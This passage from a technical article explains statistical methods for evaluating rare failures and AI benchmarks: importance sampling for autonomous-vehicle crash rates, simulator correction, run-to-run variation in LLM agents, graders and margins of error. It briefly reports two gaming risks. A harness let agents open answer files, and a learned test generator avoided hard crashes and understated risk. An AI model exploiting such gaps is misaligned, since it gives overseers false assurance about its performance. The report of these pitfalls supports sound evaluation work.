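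Spending half of the tests on ordinary hours satisfies the condition but makes the estimate unstable. Suppose the tester runs 20,000 tests, of which 10,000 are approaches to people and 10,000 are ordinary hours. A missed person now has a weight of about 0.0002, and a missed tree has a weight of 2. The ordinary hours have only a 1% chance of including a missed tree. In 99 out of 100 such runs, the tester therefore reports about one miss per million hours, which is half the true rate. In the remaining run, a single missed tree raises the estimate to about 101 per million, or 50 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but hardly any single run comes close to the true rate.

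Testing the detector on trees and people separately is much better. If a train meets a tree every 1,000 hours and the detector misses 0.1% of trees, about 10,000 approaches to people and 33,000 to trees are enough to estimate the total number of misses per hour with a relative standard error of 10%. Ordinary testing would take 50 million hours to reach the same precision.

Some simple checks can reveal a bad $q$. The weights of all the tests, including those without a failure, should average about 1. In the test with people only, they average 0.0001, because the test covers only a ten-thousandth of the profile. A tester can also calculate the effective number of failures,

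$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

where the sums run over the failures. For 100 missed people with equal weights it is 100. Adding the one missed tree reduces it to 1.02, so the whole estimate depends on one event. The same formula applied to all 20,000 tests gives about 10,000 and no warning.

Neither check helps in the 99 tests where no tree was missed, because the weights look normal. The tester can still use the ordinary hours to report an upper limit on the miss rate. Ten thousand hours without a miss only support a limit of about 300 misses per million hours, which is 300 times the estimate, and a certifier should see both figures.

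Testers can also cap the weights. Weng and colleagues assume that weights have an upper limit and note that testers can enforce one by truncation. With a cap of 0.01, the estimate from the unlucky test in the example would be 1.5 misses per million hours instead of 101. However, the average over many tests would fall to about one per million hours, because the cap removes most of the contribution from trees. Capping is therefore reasonable for a few large weights, but it cannot correct for a $q$ that undersamples a whole type of failure.

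### Mostly ordinary traffic

The train tester could list people and trees as hazards, but danger on a highway often comes from a sequence of moves, such as one car cutting in while another blocks the way out. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulation for estimating crash rates in such traffic, called the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE).

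The researchers began with recordings of human drivers in Michigan, keeping only highway driving in daylight on dry roads. This left more than 186 million data points, with about 14,000 lane changes. For each situation, such as a certain gap and difference in speed, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. These frequencies serve as $p$. In the ordinary simulation, every surrounding vehicle draws a manoeuvre from them once a second.

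NADE changes only a few of these draws. For each manoeuvre $u$ that a nearby vehicle could make, the software multiplies its ordinary probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the vehicle under test. The product, $V(u)$, is called the criticality. It is zero for most manoeuvres, because they are either harmless or never happen. The tester does not know how the vehicle under test will react, so the software uses a surrogate, a standard model of driving behaviour, to estimate the chance of a crash. It then picks the vehicle with the highest total criticality, $C$, and draws its manoeuvre from

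$$q(u)=\varepsilon\,p(u)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u)}{C}.$$

All other vehicles drive normally. Suppose a car has a one in 1,000 chance of cutting in, and only that manoeuvre is dangerous. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, it cuts in about half the time. A cut-in then has a weight of about 0.002, and any other manoeuvre has a weight of 2. The first term of the formula ensures that every manoeuvre human drivers make remains possible, even if the surrogate wrongly rates it as harmless. It also limits the weight at each altered moment to $1/\varepsilon$.

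The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at all its altered moments, so NADE has to alter as few moments as possible. If each altered manoeuvre raised the average squared weight by 10% and were unrelated to the crash, ten of them would multiply the number of tests needed by 2.6, and 100 by about 14,000. In trials with two simulated vehicles, NADE altered 1.7% and 1.5% of nearby manoeuvres, or fewer than two per 400 m run on average.

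Feng and colleagues stopped each test when the relative half-width, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate, reached 0.3. At that threshold, an estimate of 2 crashes per million miles would have an interval from 1.4 to 2.6. Reaching it at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes in ordinary simulation. The table shows how many 400 m runs each method needed. The repeats used three values of $\varepsilon$, with ten tests for each.

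| Vehicle under test | Ordinary simulation | NADE, main result | NADE, averages of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-I, a conventional driver model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 114,000 to 185,000 |
| AV-II, trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | 2,270 to 9,400 |

Feng and colleagues describe NADE as about 500 times faster for AV-I and 6,000 times faster for AV-II. The repeats imply factors of about 240 to 390 for AV-I and 15,000 to 62,000 for AV-II, so the speedup is known only roughly. The weights are essential because AV-II crashed in 4.6% of its NADE runs, nearly 300,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic.

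The stopping rule can stop too early because it calculates the half-width from only the weights seen so far. In the train test with half ordinary hours, it would typically stop after about 6,000 tests and 30 missed people. There is a 99.7% chance that no missed tree would have appeared by then. In that case, the tester would report half the true rate, and the estimate would look precise. Weng and colleagues found that repeated NADE runs often gave inconsistent results, and they use a rule that also accounts for the largest possible weight.

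### Learning which cases to test

If the surrogate drives differently from the vehicle under test, NADE will generate the wrong dangerous situations. The estimate will still be right on average, but the test will take longer. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore uses several surrogates and adjusts $q$ towards the best choice for each vehicle. This is a form of adaptive importance sampling, in which the tester updates $q$ as results come in and weights each result using the $q$ from which its case was drawn.

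One adaptive technique is the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits $q$ to the failures found so far. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites earlier work that used it to evaluate lane changes 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

Adaptive testing can overlook failures if chance results in early rounds determine what gets tested later. Suppose the train tester runs 500 approaches by day and 500 at night, and finds nine misses, all at night. Even if the detector misses 0.2% of obstacles by day, there is a 37% chance of seeing no daytime misses in 500 approaches. A tester who then ran only night approaches would never discover the daytime misses. Reserving a fixed share of every round for daylight prevents this.

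The Michigan group had a similar problem when they used a neural network to choose $q$. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the network to decide how often the most critical vehicle should make a dangerous move. Crashes are so rare that the network learned almost nothing from ordinary training data. They therefore discarded over 99% of the time steps, keeping only those in which a surrounding vehicle's move could affect the chance of a crash.

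The network was trained to make the estimate vary as little as possible. When it also selected its own training cases, it could do this by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Collecting all the training data with a fixed rule solved the problem. The rule selected a dangerous move 1% of the time at critical moments and otherwise followed normal driving.

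The trained network needed about 91,000 runs of 400 m on a simulated two-lane highway, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulation. For 25 km trips the reduction was smaller, about 940-fold. The team also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, and reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after 156 runs on one and 117 on the other. They estimated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million runs on each track. But they simplified the traffic models to make the track tests manageable, and the car received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so its crash rate in these tests is not an estimate of its crash rate on public roads.

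### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Some tests look for failures without trying to measure how often they occur. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest the test car and cause as many crashes as possible. It learned, for example, to surround the car with three vehicles. A developer can learn a lot from such a crash but can't tell from this test how often human drivers would cause it.

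The number of failures a search finds depends on how the search works and when it stops, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of failure. If a search finds 200 failures in detector A and 20 in detector B, A's may all be variations on one strange reflection that occurs once a decade, while B's may be failures to detect people in light fog. A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit on the failure probability either. To turn the results into a rate, the tester would need to know how likely each case is in use and how likely the search was to draw it, and would have to keep the cases that passed.

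In the group's latest work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose two separate tests that an outside body could run. The Behavioral Competency Test, like a driving test, covers known situations at several levels of risk. By design, it does not estimate a crash rate, which is the purpose of the Driving Intelligence Test, using NADE.

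*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 parts of the competency test. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. The testers chose more of the high-risk cases, so this figure does not show how often the system would hit such pedestrians in a city. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, the Driving Intelligence Test gave a rate of 0.00301 crashes per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers is about 1,000 times lower. Ordinary simulation of a system that crashes this often would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, so importance sampling saves much less testing than it would for a good system.

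A second laboratory might struggle to reproduce this $q$ from the text. Liu and colleagues describe a weighted average of normal and dangerous driving, but their printed formula leaves out normal driving and sets $\varepsilon$ to 3,000, even though a share cannot exceed 1. The laboratory would need the code to check that every possible crash can occur in the test.

Estimating failure rates can also reveal new failures. During the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware.Universe sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after replanning its path around another vehicle, and its developers fixed the fault. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise aim to choose cases from recorded driving that both resemble real conditions and cover dangerous situations.

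Developers can also use the dangerous cases for training. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. In simulated tests, near misses were a thousand times more common than crashes. A vehicle trained this way needs a separate test, since it may have learned to handle the simulated traffic's particular moves.

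### Error in the simulator

When the tests run in a simulator, importance sampling estimates the failure rate in the simulator. If the detector misses 0.6% of simulated people and 1% of real ones, the estimate will be 40% too low however many tests the tester runs.

Liu and colleagues identify two main sources of this error, the simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people. They avoided the first by giving Autoware.Universe the exact position of every object, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. Such a test can assess a vehicle's decisions, but it would be useless for the train detector, whose only task is perception.

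To make the traffic realistic, the researchers made simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusted how often each kind of error occurred until the mix of crashes resembled that in real crash statistics. The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the tuning. It also provides little evidence of how human drivers would react to an automated car that stops unexpectedly.

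Robot researchers have more direct evidence, because they can run the same task in simulation and in reality. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a learned world model, a network that predicts video of what happens when a robot acts. The study compared six robot control policies on the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 judging success from the predicted videos. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This is strong evidence that the model can rank policies, but it does not show that the predicted rates are accurate, because the correlation would be perfect even if a simulator overstated every policy's success by 10 percentage points.

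Paired trials can correct such an error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) picks environments at random for real trials, simulates the same ones, and adds a large number of other simulations. It combines them by prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of true results to correct a large set of predictions. In its simplest form, with $N$ simulations and $n$ pairs, the estimate is

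$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i),$$

where $s$ is a simulated result and $y$ a real one. The second term measures the simulator's average error and removes it.

Suppose the train tester simulates 10,000 approaches to a dummy, and the detector misses 3.2% of them. The tester then runs 500 further approaches both on the track and in the simulator, and the detector misses 25 real dummies and 15 simulated ones. The simulator's miss rate is therefore 2 percentage points too low, and the corrected rate is 5.2%. If the detector missed both the real and the simulated dummy in 13 of the 500 approaches, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points. The standard error from the real approaches alone would be 0.97 points, so adding the simulations reduces it about as much as running 300 more real approaches would.

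The benefit depends on whether the system fails in the same cases in the simulator as in reality. If only one miss had occurred in both versions, the standard error would rise to 1.24 points, and the tester would do better without the simulator. The pairs must also cover the conditions in the claim, because approaches staged only on dry days cannot correct the simulator's errors in rain.

Real trials are expensive, so it matters which ones a tester runs. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) runs at most 100 trials and uses the results so far to choose the next camera position, table height and object position. Because trials chosen this way are not a simple random sample, a tester who wanted to use them as pairs would have to correct for how they were chosen.

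Paired trials cannot directly confirm a failure rate of one in a million hours, because a few hundred real hours would almost certainly contain no failure. They are more useful for estimating the miss rate when a person is on the track, but this still takes many pairs. If the simulator and the track agreed in all of 300 paired approaches, they could still disagree in up to 1% of cases, at 95% confidence. That is as large as the 1% miss rate the tester wants to check, so the real rate could be twice the simulated one.

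## Measuring variation between runs and reporting uncertainty

In the paired trials above, the tester ran each approach once on the track and once in the simulator. If the tester repeated an approach on the track, the detector might miss a dummy that it had found the first time. Language models' results often vary between runs too, and the variation can exceed the differences that buyers use to choose between products.

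Some of the best measurements of variation between runs come from coding agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search command or a web browser. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs for each of 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings. The runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who publishes a single run could therefore report a 3-point improvement when the agent has not improved.

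### What changes when a tester repeats a test

| What changes | How it shows | What the tester should usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of outputs | The system answers the same question differently | Keep the setting that users will have and repeat each case |
| Rounding in the hardware | Answers differ even with random choice turned off | Record the hardware and number format |
| Prompt wording and format | The score changes although the task is the same | Fix the prompt if the product fixes it, otherwise vary it |
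| Tools and harness | The score shifts by a similar amount in every run | Fix the code and publish it |
| Time and memory limits | Tasks crash or run out of time | Fix the limits and count crashes separately |
| Reset of the environment | Files or bookings left by one run affect the next | Reset everything before each run |
| Grader | The same response gets different marks | Fix the grader for a narrow claim, vary it for a broad one |

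A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so many testers use zero and expect identical answers.

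A language model often gives different answers to identical requests, even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

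The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after it may then differ.

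Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, instead attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU, the type of chip that runs most models. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is more convincing, because repeating one multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU with the batch unchanged gave identical results. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are useful under either explanation. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 percentage points with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation with BF16 was 1.04 points.

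Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the change raised processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. The results still depend on the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results across different types.

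Small differences between runs matter more in long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by the same agent, at temperature zero, to add a function to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt, the agent then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

### Prompts, tools and limits

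The effect of the prompt varies widely between tests. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. But Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Some sensitivity to prompts may come from the grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) warns that rule-based scoring often fails when answers depart from the expected format. If one prompt leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a rule that looks for the letter will mark a correct answer as wrong. A tester who sees a large effect should read some of the answers to check whether the grader caused it.

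The harness can matter even more. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 repaired 63.5% of the faults with one harness and 34.9% with the other. A harness can also contain errors that repetition will not reveal because they would recur in every run. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that its own harness let agents open a file containing the correct answers, and that a missing software component made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

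Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how memory and processor limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The same model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Removing the limits also reduced the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes and the score hardly changed. Beyond that, agents could succeed with heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, so the test was measuring a different ability. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

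Anthropic recommends specifying both the memory guaranteed to each task and the higher limit at which the system stops the task. It recommends setting these so that scores at the two levels are statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this effect. Five runs in the same hour may therefore vary less than five runs on different days.

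The train detector has no temperature setting, but time limits can affect it. If its onboard computer falls behind and skips images, the detector may report an obstacle too late. A tester who replays recordings on a faster laboratory computer would not see this delay.

Resetting the environment between runs removes only one cause of variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and restores the software to an identical state before every run, but one model's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs.

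Infrastructure problems can also reduce the number of cases a model is tested on. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to a score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved.

### Graders

A grader can be a set of rules, a person or another language model, but it has to check the right outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", and the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation.

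Messing had three language models grade 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from graders reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A much larger design with eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost.

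In Messing's safety test and a second application, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so a margin reported as ±1 point should have been about ±2 to ±3. The choice of grader adds uncertainty to the claim that 94% of responses are safe, but not to the claim that a particular named grader rates 94% of them as safe. The tester also needs some answers with known correct marks to check the graders.

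Errors from faulty tasks are hard to notice because they can be the same in every run. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken.

### The cost of fixing every setting

A tester who fixes every setting can get the same result each time, but the result describes only that combination of settings. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts under normal use. With every setting fixed, the tester will record either a correct answer every time or a wrong one every time, and neither result shows the 40% error rate that users will see.

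Holding a setting fixed can also change the average score. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests with one harness, the agent DeepSWE-preview repaired 31.4% of faults at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Testing at zero would therefore understate by 11 points the performance of a product that runs at 1.0. It would also be no more repeatable, since the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point at both temperatures.

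Fixed settings are still useful for finding bugs. For a performance claim, the tester should fix only the settings that the product itself fixes and let the rest vary as they would in use. For example, if a company's software always wraps the user's question in the same instructions, those instructions are part of the system and should stay fixed.

### Two margins for one score

After repeating each case, a tester has two kinds of variation to report. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) shows that the margin of error depends on whether the tester wants to measure benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy.

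Suppose question $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of getting a correct answer. The variance between questions, $\sigma_B^2$, is the variance of these probabilities. The variance within questions, $\sigma_W^2$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and comes from different answers to the same question. With $N$ questions and $K$ independent runs of each, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{NK}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalised}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{NK}}.$$

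Only the second formula includes the variance between questions, because benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set.

For example, a model answers 200 questions five times each and gets 80% of the answers right. The variance is 0.10 between questions and 0.06 between repeated answers to the same question. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is $\sqrt{0.06/1{,}000}$, or 0.77 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.5 points. The standard error for generalised accuracy is $\sqrt{0.10/200+0.06/1{,}000}$, or 2.37 points, which gives a margin of 4.6 points.

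| Test | Answers | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | 200 | ±3.4 points | ±5.5 points |
| 200 questions, 5 runs | 1,000 | ±1.5 | ±4.6 |
| 200 questions, 20 runs | 4,000 | ±0.8 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run | 1,000 | ±1.5 | ±2.5 |

Going from five runs to 20 halves the first margin but barely changes the second, which cannot fall below 4.4 points with 200 questions. A tester who can collect 1,000 answers and wants to estimate generalised accuracy should therefore ask 1,000 different questions. The tester still needs a few repeats to estimate the variance within questions.

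A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 answers from 200 questions as 1,000 independent cases. This gives a margin of 2.5 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalised accuracy. The correct margin for generalised accuracy is based on the variance of the 200 question averages, which is 0.10 + 0.06/5 = 0.112. Dividing this variance by 200 gives the square of the standard error.

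*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends estimating the variation in benchmark accuracy between runs from the results for each question instead of from the spread of the run totals. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five runs, using only the five totals makes the variance of the estimate about 500 times larger.

The second formula can also include variation from other settings, such as prompt wording. Suppose accuracy varies between reasonable prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. A test with one wording then has a margin of 6.1 points, instead of 4.6, for performance across all wordings. If each of the five runs uses a different wording, the margin falls to 5.0 points without any extra runs. With a single wording, the margin cannot fall below 3.9 points, no matter how many questions the tester adds. In Messing's simulations, intervals that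 ignore such choices become narrower and contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows.

Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity when only the benchmark's own questions matter, as in the driving theory test Wang mentions, whose questions are all published. Most claims about a system in use concern a wider population, so they need generalised accuracy. For the train detector, this means performance over all approaches in the operational profile, not only the recorded ones.

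For a language model, the wider population is harder to define. Keller and colleagues describe it as all potential items similar to those in the benchmark, which leaves open what counts as similar. If a benchmark includes only questions that earlier models got wrong, the wider margin does not cover ordinary questions.

### What mixed models add and assume

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ answers question $i$ correctly follows

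$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j+b_i.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the system's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The logarithm keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each system but treats the questions as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. If $\theta$ is 2 and the standard deviation of $b$ is 1, the system has an 88% chance of answering an average question correctly, 73% for a question one standard deviation harder, and 95% for a question one standard deviation easier. Its accuracy over the whole population of questions is about 85%.

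Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and a plain average gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. Intervals calculated by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions were valid for generalised accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

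Mixed models can also show where adding questions or repeating runs would help most. NIST describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and one about whether an argument is logically valid, on which a group of AI models scored about 83% on average. On the table task, the AI models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help most on the table task, while repeating runs would help more on the logic task.

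GPQA-Diamond's question writers rated how hard each question was, but their ratings were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for models. People and models may struggle with different questions, or the ratings may be wrong.

The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions. The simple model above assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that questions are independent, and that each question is equally hard for every system after allowing for ability. Messing's more detailed model allows for some interactions, such as a grader that is strict only on certain responses. It still assumes that repeated runs are interchangeable and that the random effects are independent and average zero.

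Data leakage could break several of these assumptions. If one AI model has memorised half of the questions, those questions become easy for that model alone, and a single ability no longer describes it. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions. A certifier should ask for those checks, and for the simpler interval alongside the mixed model's. If the two intervals lead to different decisions, testing on more questions would give better evidence than fitting a more elaborate statistical model.

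### Questions that come in groups

Questions about the same text can be correlated, like approaches recorded on the same night. Suppose the 200 questions in the example consist of five questions on each of 40 texts, and the success probabilities of questions on the same text have a correlation of 0.3. By the earlier formula for correlated cases, the contribution of the variance between questions is multiplied by 2.2. This raises the margin for generalised accuracy from 4.6 to 6.7 points, but the margin for benchmark accuracy stays at 1.5 points because the texts are fixed, as the questions are.

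To get the wider margin without estimating the correlation, the tester can average the results for each text, then divide the standard deviation of the 40 averages by $\sqrt{40}$. Wang credits Miller (2024) with a correction for such groups and calls it potentially impactful, but did not apply it.

Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains how defence testers add a random effect for each day so that their conclusions can apply beyond the few days of the test. The tester of the train detector could add one for each night, but three or four nights would be too few for any model to reliably estimate how much nights differ.

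### Comparing two systems

Two systems usually have trouble with many of the same questions, so a tester can compare them more precisely by giving both the same set, which is called a paired comparison. An unusually hard question lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

Suppose a second model has about the same accuracy and variances as the example model, and the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. The 95% margins for the difference between their generalised accuracies are as follows.

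| 200 questions per model | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | ±7.8 points | ±6.6 points | ±6.3 points |
| Same questions | ±5.2 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 |

A 3-point lead would be significant only if both systems answered the same questions and were run at least five times. Repeated runs help much more when comparing two systems than when estimating one system's score, because pairing the results by question removes most of the variance between questions. What remains is mostly variance between runs on the same question, which averaging over runs reduces.

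Wang also found that variation in the answers was typically larger than variation from the choice of questions in a large set of real comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if each has its own margin of error and gives one answer per problem. Pairing the models' results by problem and averaging over repeated answers can reduce this to 2 to 4 points. Wang's data come only from tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of score.

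Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs give a tester an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With the median standard deviation they observed, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts are for detecting an improvement on the same 500 faults. A tester who wants to know whether the better agent would also perform better on other faults has to include the variance between faults.

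Differences in set-up can undo the benefits of pairing. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points until testers have documented and matched the configurations.

### What consistency adds to average accuracy

Two agents can have the same average accuracy but suit different uses. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both average 80%. If each task is run five times, A succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks and B on only 33%. But B succeeds at least once on nearly every task, while A still succeeds on only 80%.

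An operator could send A's 20 difficult tasks to a person. B would be more useful where someone can check each result and try again. Real agents lie between these extremes. With one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview repaired 34.4% of faults on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds a broader set of 12 metrics, in four groups, around this distinction. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), a response to draft guidance on benchmark testing, summarised the study's results for 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The final version of the study covers 15 models.

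| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether its confidence is higher on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails. The Brier score combines both, using the squared gap between confidence and result. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but serious failures.

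The researchers ran 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 checked customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times each. For a task with an observed success rate of $\hat p$, outcome consistency is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. They averaged this over all tasks. With many runs, the average equals $1-4\sigma_W^2$, so it measures the variance within questions on a different scale. The model with a variance of 0.06 would score 0.76, agent A would score 1, and agent B would score 0.36.

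The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2, because five results cannot split evenly and often come out 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance. Laboratories comparing scores should therefore use the same number of runs or correct for the difference. The formula has changed since the first version of the study, in which outside readers noticed a mistake. According to Princeton University, the original formula gave a task zero if even one run ended differently from the others.

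A poor agent can still be highly consistent. In the tracker's table, the least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it fails most tasks every time. An agent that succeeds on 74.6% of tasks has a similar consistency of 0.83. Consistent failures can also all affect the same group of people, so the train detector needs a separate requirement for each group.

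Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions across runs but in different orders. Calibration improved noticeably, but rewording the instructions still lowered many models' scores.

The evidence for a general lag is limited. The study used two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness might give different results. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran at their defaults, so comparisons between reasoning and other models also reflect different settings. The overall score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally, and other weights could produce a different trend. The individual metrics are more useful to a buyer, who can choose the ones that matter for a particular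 task.

### What a test report should disclose

Readers need to know which margin applies and which causes of variation it includes. For the 200-question example, a tester could report the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Generalised accuracy on questions like those in a bank of 5,000 |
| System | Exact model version, temperature 1.0, the product's own fixed instructions |
| Cases | 200 drawn at random from the bank, none left out |
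| Runs | Five per question, on five different days, all included |
| Harness and limits | Code version, 4 GB of memory guaranteed, stopped at 12 GB or after 10 minutes |
| Hardware | The provider's server, with GPU type and number format unknown |
| Failures of the test itself | Four answers lost to server errors and counted as wrong |
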